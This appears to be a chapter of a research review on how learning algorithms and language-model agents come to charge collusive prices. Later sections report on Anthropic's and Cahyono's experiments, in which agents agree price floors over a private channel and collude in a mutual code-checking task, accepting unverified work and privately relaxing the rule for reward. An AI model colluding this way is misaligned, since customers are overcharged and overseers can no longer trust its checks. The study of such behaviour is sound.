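Two findings suggested that retaliation was holding prices up. First, the forced price cut almost always lost money. Second, when the programs valued next round's profit at 35% of this round's, instead of 95%, the index fell to 0.16, little more than the 0.12 that rounding can produce. This drop fits the theory of enforcement, since threats deter only agents that value later profits. But the index rose slightly when the programs cared even less about the future, which the theory doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that reducing the weight on future profit also changed how fast the programs learned.

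### Faster learners

Frick kept the same market but replaced the table with soft actor-critic, a method that uses two neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates the long-run value of any price in any situation. The other, the actor, takes the last two prices and produces an average price and a spread, from which the program draws its next price. The programs observe only market prices and their own profits. They get high prices within about 50,000 rounds, for three main reasons:

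- **Each result changes many estimates.** A Q-learning table treats 1.70 and 1.74 as unrelated. A network that learns something about 1.70 also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices.
- **The programs reuse old rounds.** They store up to 100,000 past rounds and learn from a random sample of 128 in every new round. Q-learning uses each round once.
- **Exploration goes where it is useful.** The method requires a certain amount of randomness on average, but the program can price steadily in familiar situations and experiment in unfamiliar ones.

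Frick's programs also maximise average profit, which avoids a problem with Q-learning's fixed weight on the next round. If a round lasts an hour, a weight of 0.95 per round means profit a day away counts only 29% as much as profit now.

Frick calculates that 50,000 rounds would take about six years at one round per hour. This is far shorter than the 97 years that 850,000 rounds would take, but longer than the couple of years over which economists saw margins rise at German petrol stations.

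The outcome was also milder. Over 100 sessions the index averaged about 0.30, which corresponds to a price of roughly 1.56, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Two firms pricing at random over the same range would have an index of 0.4 to 0.5, so a typical session was not a strong cartel. However, prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed, so the programs did not simply stay at their random start.

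Frick then froze the programs and forced one to cut its price for one round to the most profitable short-run level. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases the rival retaliated for about one round, and then both firms raised prices in small matching steps. The 36% is hard to interpret because the figure was already 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still near the competitive level and there was little to gain from a cut. It fell to 29% at 30,000 rounds before rising again. When a cut raised profit, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less, so a firm could easily overlook it.

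More firms made coordination harder. With three firms, the average index was about 0.25 and the cut was unprofitable in 30% of cases. With four, the firms took about 100,000 rounds to learn to punish.

Another of Frick's results may matter more for timing. Programs using proximal policy optimisation, which developers also use to train language models, passed an index of 0.80 in around 5,000 rounds, or seven months at one round per hour. They got there by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. A firm could have exploited them by undercutting, but customers would have paid the high price until a firm did so.

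### Collusion or poor learning?

Several economists have argued that results like these come from programs that learn badly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among Q-learning programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish rivals for cutting them. They also tested programs that, after each round, estimated what every price would have earned and updated the value they assigned to each one. These programs learned much faster and typically settled at competitive prices.

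Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that the result came from how Asker and colleagues' programs explored. The programs' tables began with estimated earnings far higher than any price could bring in. A program tries a price, earns less than the table's entry for it, lowers that entry and moves on to another price, until the entries match what it actually earns. It then stops experimenting, even if it has settled on a poor choice.

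To test this, Calvano and colleagues simulated a market in which the product costs 1 to make, customers will pay up to 2, and everyone buys from the cheaper firm. Programs without memory settled at about 1.07, the lowest listed price above cost, if they had explored at random, and much higher if they had started with the inflated entries. Programs with memory that explored at random charged high prices only if they gave enough weight to the future, and only these high prices were backed by punishment in the forced-cut test. Calvano and colleagues point out that somebody has to supply the programs that update every entry with a model of the market. Asker and colleagues' version assumed that rivals would behave competitively.

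This answers the objection for one kind of program, but high prices without punishment also appear elsewhere. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied bandit algorithms, which track only their own choices and payoffs and have no information that a rival exists. Each of two firms chooses a high or a low price. Suppose both earn 0.6 if both price high and 0.3 if both price low, while a firm that undercuts earns 1 and leaves its rival with 0. Now compare what a firm learns in two cases:

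| Rival's behaviour | Average from pricing high | Average from pricing low |
|---|---|---|
| Always happens to make the same choice | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chooses high or low at random | 0.3 | 0.65 |

If the two programs happen to raise and lower their prices together, each rates the high price as better. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm always do this, and Douglas and colleagues prove that they always end up pricing high. The standard example of such an algorithm is UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the option with the best average plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried. Programs that keep making some random choices forever never collude in the long run, but those that gradually stop, like the ones Calvano and colleagues studied, sometimes do.

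A regulator could require permanent randomness, but a firm would lose money by experimenting forever. A ban on using rivals' prices would not help, because these programs never see them. Douglas and colleagues found that small differences in how two UCB programs break ties may not prevent high prices either.

### A second look at the forced price cut

Even for programs with memory, the evidence of punishment is weaker than it first appeared. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed in 2022 that when one program is forced to cut its price, its rival can cut too, prices can then recover, and the undercutter can end up with a loss, even when the programs are not in equilibrium and have no punishment scheme.

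Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs trained for two million rounds each. They reproduced the main result, with an average price index of 0.67, and the forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs. Then they froze the tables and ran further tests:

- They forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it does after a cut. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same reaction earlier. Some punishment strategies do respond to any departure, so this alone is not conclusive.
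- They traced where prices went from each of the 225 possible situations. In 89% of pairs, every situation led back to the same price or cycle. Prices would therefore recover from any disturbance, whatever had caused it. This is partly a product of training, since pairs of random tables returned only 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs.
- They matched each program with a scripted rival that priced high until somebody undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it and lost the profitable arrangement for good.
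- They calculated the best possible strategy against each frozen program. It earned 17.5% more on average than the program's partner was earning. Only one pair in 1,024 consisted of two programs that could not improve on their own play.

That last figure seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check covered only a single price change, after which the program returned to its old rule, whereas their own check let a firm keep deviating. Training length also matters somewhat, since the possible gain shrank to 10.4% when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule.

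They conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find the profitable deviations. The forced-cut results still show that a one-round price cut usually fails, so a rival that tries one and gives up will leave the high price in place. A firm that keeps experimenting has a better chance of lowering it.

### Meeting a stranger

All these tests paired each program with the partner it had trained with. A firm that trains its agent in simulation can't do that unless its competitor happens to use the other program from the same pair. When Calvano and colleagues matched their trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then partly recovered. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* reports that the recovery took roughly 40,000 rounds, which is about 14 months if prices change every 15 minutes.

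Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise with learning switched off, to find out what the programs carry over to new partners. Over 2,000 random matchings, the average price index dropped from 0.67 to 0.13, and 7% of the new pairs priced below the competitive level. The index still fell to 0.14 when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Each program had learned to respond to the situations its original partner produced, and a new partner took it into parts of the table it had barely visited. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had found a similar collapse with 20 prices.

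This suggests that a firm gets little out of training a colluding agent alone. But a real agent would normally keep adapting, at a speed its owner chose. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang tested agents like this in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and sorted the resulting policies into three groups: those that colluded little with their training partner, those that colluded but were easy to exploit, and those that colluded and also did well against a rival playing its best response. A fourth group started with random tables. They combined the groups with fast, medium and slow learning rates to get ten strategies, then matched programs that had not trained together for 10,000 rounds of play.

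They then looked for equilibria among the strategies, meaning combinations where neither firm would earn more by choosing a different one. This addresses another of den Boer and colleagues' objections, that a sensible firm would not use an algorithm its competitor can exploit. With equal costs, collusion survived:

| Programs that meet | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Partners from the same training run, or identical random starts | Above 0.80 |
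| Strangers from the exploitable group, both learning fast (an equilibrium) | About 0.70 |
| Random starts, both learning fast (easily exploited by other strategies) | About 0.65 |
| Strangers using a mixture of strategies (another equilibrium) | About 0.50 |

Strangers can reach high prices in about three months at 15 minutes per round, much sooner than the 40,000 rounds of the earlier rematching. The starting values may be part of the reason. Luo and colleagues rescaled every table in these runs so that its values matched successful collusion, which resembles the inflated entries behind the high prices in Asker and colleagues' simulations. The index fell when the starting values were lower. Luo and colleagues interpret the starting values as a belief about whether the rival will cooperate, but they report no evidence of credible threats between trained partners. The 0.70 result is therefore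 stronger evidence that prices can rise quickly than that the agents are enforcing high prices.

Collusion was also weaker when play lasted only 3,000 rounds, or about a month. In a shorter game, a firm has less time to recover the profit it gives up while teaching a rival to cooperate.

Unequal costs made a bigger difference. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the lower-cost firm did best with a policy from the group that colluded little, and high prices no longer persisted. Calvano and colleagues found an index of 0.76 with a much larger cost gap, but their two programs had the same learning settings. Real competitors rarely have identical costs, so simulations of identical firms probably overstate the risk for many markets.

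UCB programs reached higher prices than Q-learning programs overall, but they were often easy for a well-chosen opponent to exploit. A Q-learning program with a random starting table was the best reply to most of them. A firm that expects its competitors to adapt might therefore avoid UCB.

### Language models in the same test

Luo and colleagues also tested two small language models from 2025, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, with four possible prices and 50 rounds of play. They "pretrained" each model by putting a record of earlier games into its prompt, without changing its weights. The opponent in those games was a copy of the same model, a robustly colluding Q-learning program, or a tit-for-tat player that copies its rival's last move. They combined these records with different instructions about how to adapt.

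GPT-5 nano mostly went straight to the competitive price. GPT-5 mini did the same when it had no record of games to read, unless the game started at high prices. But two versions of GPT-5 mini earned close to full monopoly profits against copies of themselves and against each other. One had read games against the Q-learning program and got no advice on strategy. The other had read games against tit-for-tat and was told to predict its rival's strategy and respond to it. Both were equilibrium choices among the six versions compared.

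The versions behaved differently after cooperation broke down. The version with the Q-learning record quickly returned to competitive prices when a rival undercut it. The version with the tit-for-tat record kept offering high prices and sometimes rebuilt cooperation after a long stretch of competition. All the models stopped changing their behaviour after about 30 rounds.

### What training can pass on

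A trained agent can carry a general tendency to cooperate into a new market. Some of Luo and colleagues' Q-learning policies make cooperation a rival's most profitable reply, so they can work with any rival able to learn that reply. These policies did best with a slow learning rate, which preserved what they had learned. Simpler rules may also transfer better. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion carried over to new partners when each program could see only its own last price. With 15 prices, such a program has 15 situations to learn instead of 225, which leaves less room for habits that suit only one partner.

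An agent generally can't reuse the exact responses that kept prices high with its old partner. It has to relearn them with each new partner, while charging real prices and taking real losses. Nobody has yet shown how long this takes for the faster neural-network programs. Frick leaves open whether a trained program could learn to collude with an untrained newcomer after some further training.

Firms could avoid the delay by getting their agents from the same source. If a vendor trains two programs against each other and sells them to competing shops, the programs can start near the prices they reached in training, with almost no adaptation. Luo and colleagues suggest that regulators could look for high prices that appear without a period of adjustment, which may be a sign of earlier coordination.

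For a language model, the vendor would only need to supply text. GPT-5 mini stopped adapting after 30 rounds, which would take seven and a half hours at 15 minutes per round.

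## Language-model agents that adapt within their context

GPT-5 mini could settle within 30 rounds because it only had to read a new prompt each round, not change its weights.

### How a fixed model changes its play

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, designed an experiment that several later studies have reused. Their latest version, from August 2026, includes a newer model. Two agents play the two-firm pricing game for 300 rounds, and each prompt contains:

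- an instruction to maximise long-run profit
- the cost of the product and a price above which nobody will buy
- both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, with the agent's own sales and profits
- two files, one for plans and one for insights, that the agent wrote in the previous round

The agent writes out its reasoning, replaces both files and names a price. It does not know the demand formula, and it cannot send its rival messages. One run, which used a slightly different instruction, began like this:

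| Round | Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.33 |

After selling little at 2.50, the agent undercut its rival for two rounds and made its best profits. By round 9 both firms charged 1.80, which gives a collusion index of 0.9. They may not have stayed there, since the agent had still written in its notes that it should charge 0.25 to 0.50 less than its rival. But a Q-learning program would have updated only nine of its 3,375 table entries in those nine rounds.

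The model can skip most of the exploration because it has already learned a good deal about markets. When Fish and colleagues asked agents that had seen no data whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the agents answered yes all 20 times. The model can also choose its experiments and generalise from them. For example, if few customers buy at 2.50, it doesn't need to try 2.60.

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language model can also anticipate retaliation it has never experienced. It can write in its notes whether a punishment is still under way, which Frick's neural-network programs can't track because their input covers too little of the past.

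In three runs as a lone seller, GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds. In a further test, it reached that price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes between rounds, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, from a single run, of a language model adapting quickly to a predictable rival. The rival raised its price one step after every round with a sale and lowered it one step after every round without one. From round 3 onwards, the language model charged exactly the same price as the rival. Tied sellers split the customers, so the rival kept making sales and raising its price, and both reached the highest allowed price in round 21. When bandit and reinforcement-learning programs played each other in the same kind of market, they took a median of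 600,000 rounds to settle, mostly at competitive prices.

### Prices and prompt wording

Fish and colleagues ran pairs of GPT-4 agents 21 times with each of two instructions. In both, they asked the agent to explore different strategies and maximise long-run profit. In the first, P1, they added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. In the second, P2, they encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

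Over the last 50 rounds, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. P1 agents charged substantially more, in some runs exceeding the monopoly price of 1.92, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. The hint about lower prices seems to have changed what P2 agents paid attention to. It gave them no new knowledge, since P1 agents also knew that undercutting sells more.

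When a P1 agent met a P2 agent, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the P2 agent earned more, and the P1 agent charged less than it would have against another P1 agent. A shop that expects a P1 rival therefore has a reason to choose P2, the more aggressive instruction.

With P1, the newer model, GPT-5.2, raised prices for customers but wasn't very good at profiting from it. Its average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, while its average profit corresponds to an index of only 0.43. If all the firms had charged equal prices between the competitive and monopoly levels, the profit index would have been at least 0.70, so some firms must have charged unequal prices or prices outside that range.

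Fish and colleagues averaged prices over rounds 251 to 300 and did not count how many rounds the agents took to coordinate. Their result therefore gives only an upper limit of about 250 rounds, or two and a half days at 15 minutes per round.

### Fear of a price war

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Of 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model's written reasons may not determine its prices, so Fish and colleagues tested the connection. They went back to rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again.

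Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents, which may already have been inclined to avoid price wars. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the insights can't explain both the rise and the fall, so the agents act on what their plans contain. The effect is modest, and fear of a price war probably accounts for only part of the high prices.

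The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. After round 100, a P1 agent's price moved by 0.10 for each unit its rival's price had moved in the previous round, and a P2 agent's by 0.02. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but even a firm that cares only about current profit would follow a price cut more closely than that. When Tran and Yu forced price cuts, they found punishment in only one of nine prompted agents.

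An agent that expects a price cut to start a price war may keep its price high even if its rival would never retaliate. This saves time because neither agent first has to learn how to punish or experience a punishment.

### Agreements by round 3

Agents can coordinate even faster if they can talk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

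Without the channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but does not report how many rounds the matching took or how high the prices were. Sellers of the same product would also match each other's prices under fierce competition.

The three-round figure marks the first explicit agreement, which may not last. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, or defecting, but both lose if both defect. The agents could communicate and all settled on the same strategy, but then they all defected at the same time and reduced their total rewards.

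### Why copies of one model need less time

In a pricing game, many high prices could work as a joint strategy. Sellers with different habits need time to find one they all accept. Copies of one model are likely to think of the same price and to interpret a rival's move in the same way, so they have less to work out.

Anthropic found this kind of similarity in tasks unrelated to pricing. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Agents asked for a short story on any subject repeatedly chose the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another group, free to build anything impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program.

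Even a moderate tendency to make the same choice reduces the number of attempts two agents need to match. If every attempt were independent, two copies of a model would need 1.4 attempts on average at the match rates Ballestero and colleagues measured, compared with 3.2 for two people. Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real use, because they will have different contexts and will not all run on its own model, Claude.

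Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, provide a more direct comparison in the two-firm pricing game. Their main agent is a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They counted a market as settled once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. Two copies of this model took 195 rounds on average to meet that test, so the stable period began after about 95 rounds.

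When a version with 14 billion weights replaced one of the copies, the final price hardly changed, but the average rose to 458 rounds, so the stable stretch began after about 358 rounds, nearly four times as late. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model held a steady price while the smaller one experimented and gradually followed it. The delay is consistent with agents converging faster when they share a model, but the smaller model may just learn more slowly. Keppo and colleagues did not test two copies of the smaller model together, which would have distinguished these explanations.

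### How differences between sellers affect prices

Keppo and colleagues mainly studied whether collusion survives when firms differ. They ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They prompted "patient" agents to value next round's profit at 95% of this round's, and "short-sighted" agents to ignore next round's profit.

| Agents | Rounds by the 100-round rule | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
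| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two short-sighted | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | Never | 1.58 | 8% |
| One patient, one frozen Q-learning program | Never | 1.51 | 2% |

The rule measures stability regardless of price. Short-sighted pairs were competing, yet they met the rule sooner than patient pairs, so a short time in this table does not indicate stronger collusion.

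Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learning programs broke up the collusion because they could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Part of the reason may be that the programs were facing an unfamiliar opponent, as in the rematching experiments.

Adding sellers did not lower prices steadily. Keppo and colleagues compared prices in every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower with more sellers. The last two columns correct for this using the demand formula.

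| Patient sellers | Rounds | Price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | Never | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of three, though they may have chosen it because it is a round number. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the final round, so customers were still paying at least 15% more than under competition. More sellers made coordination slower and less stable, but the 3% figure makes a market of five look safer than it was.

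### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again led to higher prices than P2. The average price index was 0.57 for P1 pairs and −0.17 for P2 pairs, which is slightly below the competitive level. So not every model charges high prices with both instructions, as GPT-4 did.

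Garra then tried three remedies, with seven runs for each instruction:

- **A warning.** The prompt mentioned that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The index for P1 agents fell to 0.24, but six of the seven pairs still charged more than the competitive price.
- **Expected damages.** A simulated regulator deducted a penalty from profits that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. The index fell to 0.08.
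- **A third seller.** A simple program joined the market and picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. The language models' average price fell to 1.33, below the competitive price of 1.39 for this new market.

The damages worked even though the agents did not know about the regulator and saw only their reduced profits. If both firms held the monopoly price, each would earn 0.337 per round before the penalty. Under Garra's settings, the penalty would build up to about 0.163, leaving 0.174, which is less than the 0.223 each would earn by competing. Penalties could begin in round 25, while prices often did not stabilise until about round 150, so the penalties reduced the agents' profits while they were still adjusting.

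Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily add a competitor to a market. Prompts are easier to change, but their effects are less predictable. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, their average price dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost, but a firm has little reason to give its agent an instruction that eliminates nearly all its profit.

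### Did the agents learn to coordinate or start with high prices?

These studies counted very different things:

| Study | Rounds | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | At most about 250 | High average prices in rounds 251 to 300 |
| Anthropic, with a private channel | 3 | First explicit agreement on price floors |
| Anthropic, without one | Not reported | Prices matched to the penny |
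| Keppo and colleagues, two patient agents | 195 | Prices within 5% of each other for 100 rounds |
| Garra | About 150 | Prices look stable on a graph |
| Bichler and colleagues, against a simple rule | 21 | Both sellers at the highest allowed price |

A short time may also mean that the agents never had to learn to coordinate. A model may already tend to charge high prices because of its earlier training, in which case the count measures how long prices take to stabilise around that tendency.

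One of Keppo and colleagues' runs shows why this is plausible. One agent opened at 5.00 and the other at 1.80, and both ended at about 1.79. By the demand formula, 1.80 is also the best price for a seller with no rival, so the agents might have been pricing as if they were alone. The short-sighted pairs are evidence against this explanation, because they settled at 1.47, although a lone short-sighted seller would also charge 1.80.

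The agents probably spend some of the time learning about customers. In one run, a lone DeepSeek-R1 seller needed 224 rounds to find a stable price near the optimum, compared with the 195 rounds that pairs took by the 100-round rule.

GPT-5 mini shows the clearest sign of pricing by habit. Two patient agents on this model settled at 2.31, well above the monopoly price. They overcharged customers by 57%, yet each earned only 0.239, a collusion index of 0.14. Such a small gain is hard to explain as the result of learning which prices are profitable. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, the same model usually went straight to the competitive price when it had no earlier games to read, so the habit depends on the set-up.

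Other evidence suggests that the agents do respond to each other. Over the first 150 rounds, Garra's P1 agents moved their prices by 0.33 for each unit the rival had moved, compared with 0.08 over rounds 101 to 300. But P2 agents reacted even more strongly, at 0.53, and ended up with lower prices, which is possible because agents can follow a rival's price cuts as easily as its increases.

Changing an agent's partners is a better test, because habit alone should produce the same prices with any partner. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised experiment of this kind. Keeping the same partner raised prices in all twenty paired runs. It also raised prices when the agents had no way to retaliate, so shared history can raise prices without enforcement.

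Bichler and colleagues changed what the agents could see. In one design, the model read the full price history, including its rival's prices, and chose a price every round. Pairs of these agents kept prices high even in a market where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. In the other design, the model read a summary of its own results every 25 rounds and chose probabilities for a list of prices. These pairs' prices also started high but fell rapidly to near the competitive level.

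In further tests in the market with differentiated products, the format of the answer mattered little, while hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history had the largest effects. Keppo and colleagues' result for the agent that could not see its rival's prices is consistent with this. A high starting price is therefore not enough to keep prices high, and the information an agent receives about its rival also matters.

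If agents start with high prices, customers overpay from the first round, and the more useful measure is how long the high prices last. Bichler and colleagues paired one agent with a learning program that could calculate what every price would have earned. The program priced one or two steps below the agent's high price and earned 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent lowered its price, and the program's price fell too.

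## Memory and shared records that carry a strategy between agents

A language model with fixed weights keeps information from earlier rounds only in the records it can read, so those records partly determine how long a high price or a shared habit lasts. An agent's own memory can keep a strategy going after the reason for it is gone. A record that several agents read can also pass the strategy to new agents, which then skip the rounds the first agents needed to find it.

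### The mutual-checking task

Most of the evidence on an agent's own memory comes from the code-checking experiment in *Sticky Collusion*. Cahyono took the task from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents work through repeated episodes, which go like this:

1. Each agent tests a different piece of code against its specification and records whether it has a bug.
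2. The agents send each other evidence, in two messages each of at most 200 characters.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The complete log required for an acceptance runs to between 2,000 and 24,000 characters.
4. Each agent earns 10 points if its own verdict was right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict was right.
5. Each agent writes a private reflection and keeps the full history for the next episode.

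Most of the work is sound, so two agents that accept it earn 20 points each, and two that reject it earn nothing.

Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues found mutual acceptance in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs agreed on it openly, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

Cahyono tested 15 pairs on each of three models and counted collusion as formed when both members of a pair accepted for the second time. This took an average of 6 episodes for GPT-6 Luna, 3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, excluding pairs that took more than 10 episodes. Among pairs that never received a reward, both members never accepted together in 150 episodes per model, which gives the experiment a baseline of honest behavior.

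Cahyono saved each pair's history at the moment collusion formed, then resumed it several times from that point, changing one thing each time.

### Removing the incentive

The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
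| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty per unverified acceptance, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed the reward to start accepting, but they kept accepting after it stopped. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." It apparently no longer saw acceptance as a breach of the rule. Fining the agents had little effect unless a message explained the fine, and even then only GPT-6 Luna changed its behavior much.

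Simple repetition does not explain this. Cahyono took histories from before collusion, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow acceptance based on a summary. In 88 of 90 cases, the agents' first verdict under the new rule was to accept, so they could immediately drop a habit of rejecting.

The persistence may depend on the task. In a smaller test where GPT-6 Luna agents searched databases instead of checking code, the notice that the reward had ended reduced mutual acceptance to 1 episode in 25.

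### Replacing one agent

When researchers paired trained Q-learning programs with new partners, the programs' high prices mostly collapsed. Cahyono ran a similar test by wiping one agent's memory without telling either agent, which in effect replaced that agent with a newcomer.

When the reward was stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the two agents never both accepted it. But the experienced agent still accepted it in 73% of verdicts when the agent was GPT-6 Luna, 99% when it was DeepSeek and 56% when it was Gemini. The GPT-6 Luna and Gemini agents had accepted it in 88% and 100% of verdicts with their old partners, so the newcomer's refusals did have some influence on them.

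Because the reward was still in place, newcomers learned that accepting earned it, and collusion often returned. The next table shows how often collusion re-formed, meaning that both agents accepted two more times within five episodes. The figures in brackets are for two fresh agents on the same models.

| Experienced agent | GPT-6 Luna newcomer | DeepSeek newcomer | Gemini newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
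| GPT-6 Luna | 50% (13%) | 80% (33%) | 40% (7%) |
| DeepSeek | 93% (60%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (80%) |
| Gemini | 47% (13%) | 100% (60%) | 87% (27%) |

When the newcomer ran on the same model, it always rejected in the first episode, so the second mutual acceptance could not come before the third. Where collusion re-formed within the window, it took three to five episodes. Collusion also returned when the newcomer ran on a different model, in 69 of 90 mixed pairs, compared with 38 of 90 pairs when both agents were fresh.

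The experienced agent may not have taught the newcomer much. Only Gemini newcomers accepted clearly more often with an experienced partner (49%) than with another newcomer (22%). For GPT-6 Luna, the experienced agent accepted 75% of the time and the newcomer 40%. If they had decided independently, both would have accepted in 30% of episodes, close to the actual 33%. Collusion probably returns sooner mainly because only one of the two agents still has to learn to accept.

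### What a memory reset has to remove

Deleting part of the agents' memory reduced acceptance in only some models. Cahyono stopped the reward without telling the agents, then removed the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons given with each verdict. DeepSeek pairs still accepted in at least 99% of episodes whichever part was missing. Without the chat, GPT-6 Luna pairs stopped accepting completely, and acceptance among Gemini pairs fell to 45%. Gemini pairs that had begun with an open agreement still accepted in 96% of episodes without the chat, perhaps because they had restated the agreement elsewhere in their memory.

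Old memories can also expire. In a pilot with five GPT-6 Luna pairs, Cahyono let the agents remember only their most recent episodes after the reward stopped:

| What the agents remember | Both accept, episodes 1–5 | Both accept, episodes 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72% | 72% |
| Last five episodes | 24% | 0% |
| Last two episodes | 0% | Not run |

The habit faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of the agents' memory. Episodes in which the agents had accepted without a reward were not enough to sustain it. An agent with a short context might therefore lose a bad habit without any intervention, although a saved summary of the rewarded period could prevent that. Cahyono's agents kept full transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a summary would have this effect.

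Making the rule possible to follow immediately stopped nearly all the collusion, without erasing the agents' memory. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini, so they had kept the ability to check.

Their misconduct was also narrow. In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6 Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and a truthful "no" lost the partner 10 points. All 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful. An operator here would do best to fix the impossible rule, but many real incentives, such as a seller's interest in high prices, can't be fixed so simply.

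### A pricing pilot with no honest baseline

Cahyono also tried the two-firm pricing game, using GPT-6 Luna and the P1 prompt from Fish and colleagues. The agents used notes files as memory. Cahyono counted collusion as formed at the second round in which both firms charged between about 1.70 and 2.31. The lower limit is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the monopoly price. Three of five markets met this test, at rounds 13, 21 and 23. At 15 minutes per round, that is between three and six hours.

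Cahyono does not rely on the result, because fresh agents opened near the highest price they had been shown rather than at competitive prices. The two markets that failed the test stayed above the monopoly price. The number of rounds to coordination in this pilot may therefore measure how long prices took to fall into the band.

The replacement test has the same flaw. In the three markets where collusion had formed, both firms stayed in the band for all of the next 30 rounds, counted across the three markets. After one firm's memory was wiped, they were in the band for only 9 of 30 rounds, because the wiped firm charged even more. A monitor that counted "collusive" rounds would have recorded an improvement while customers paid higher prices.

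### How a shared record spreads cheating

A newcomer in Cahyono's task had to learn from its own rewards, but agents that share a record can learn a strategy from other agents' results.

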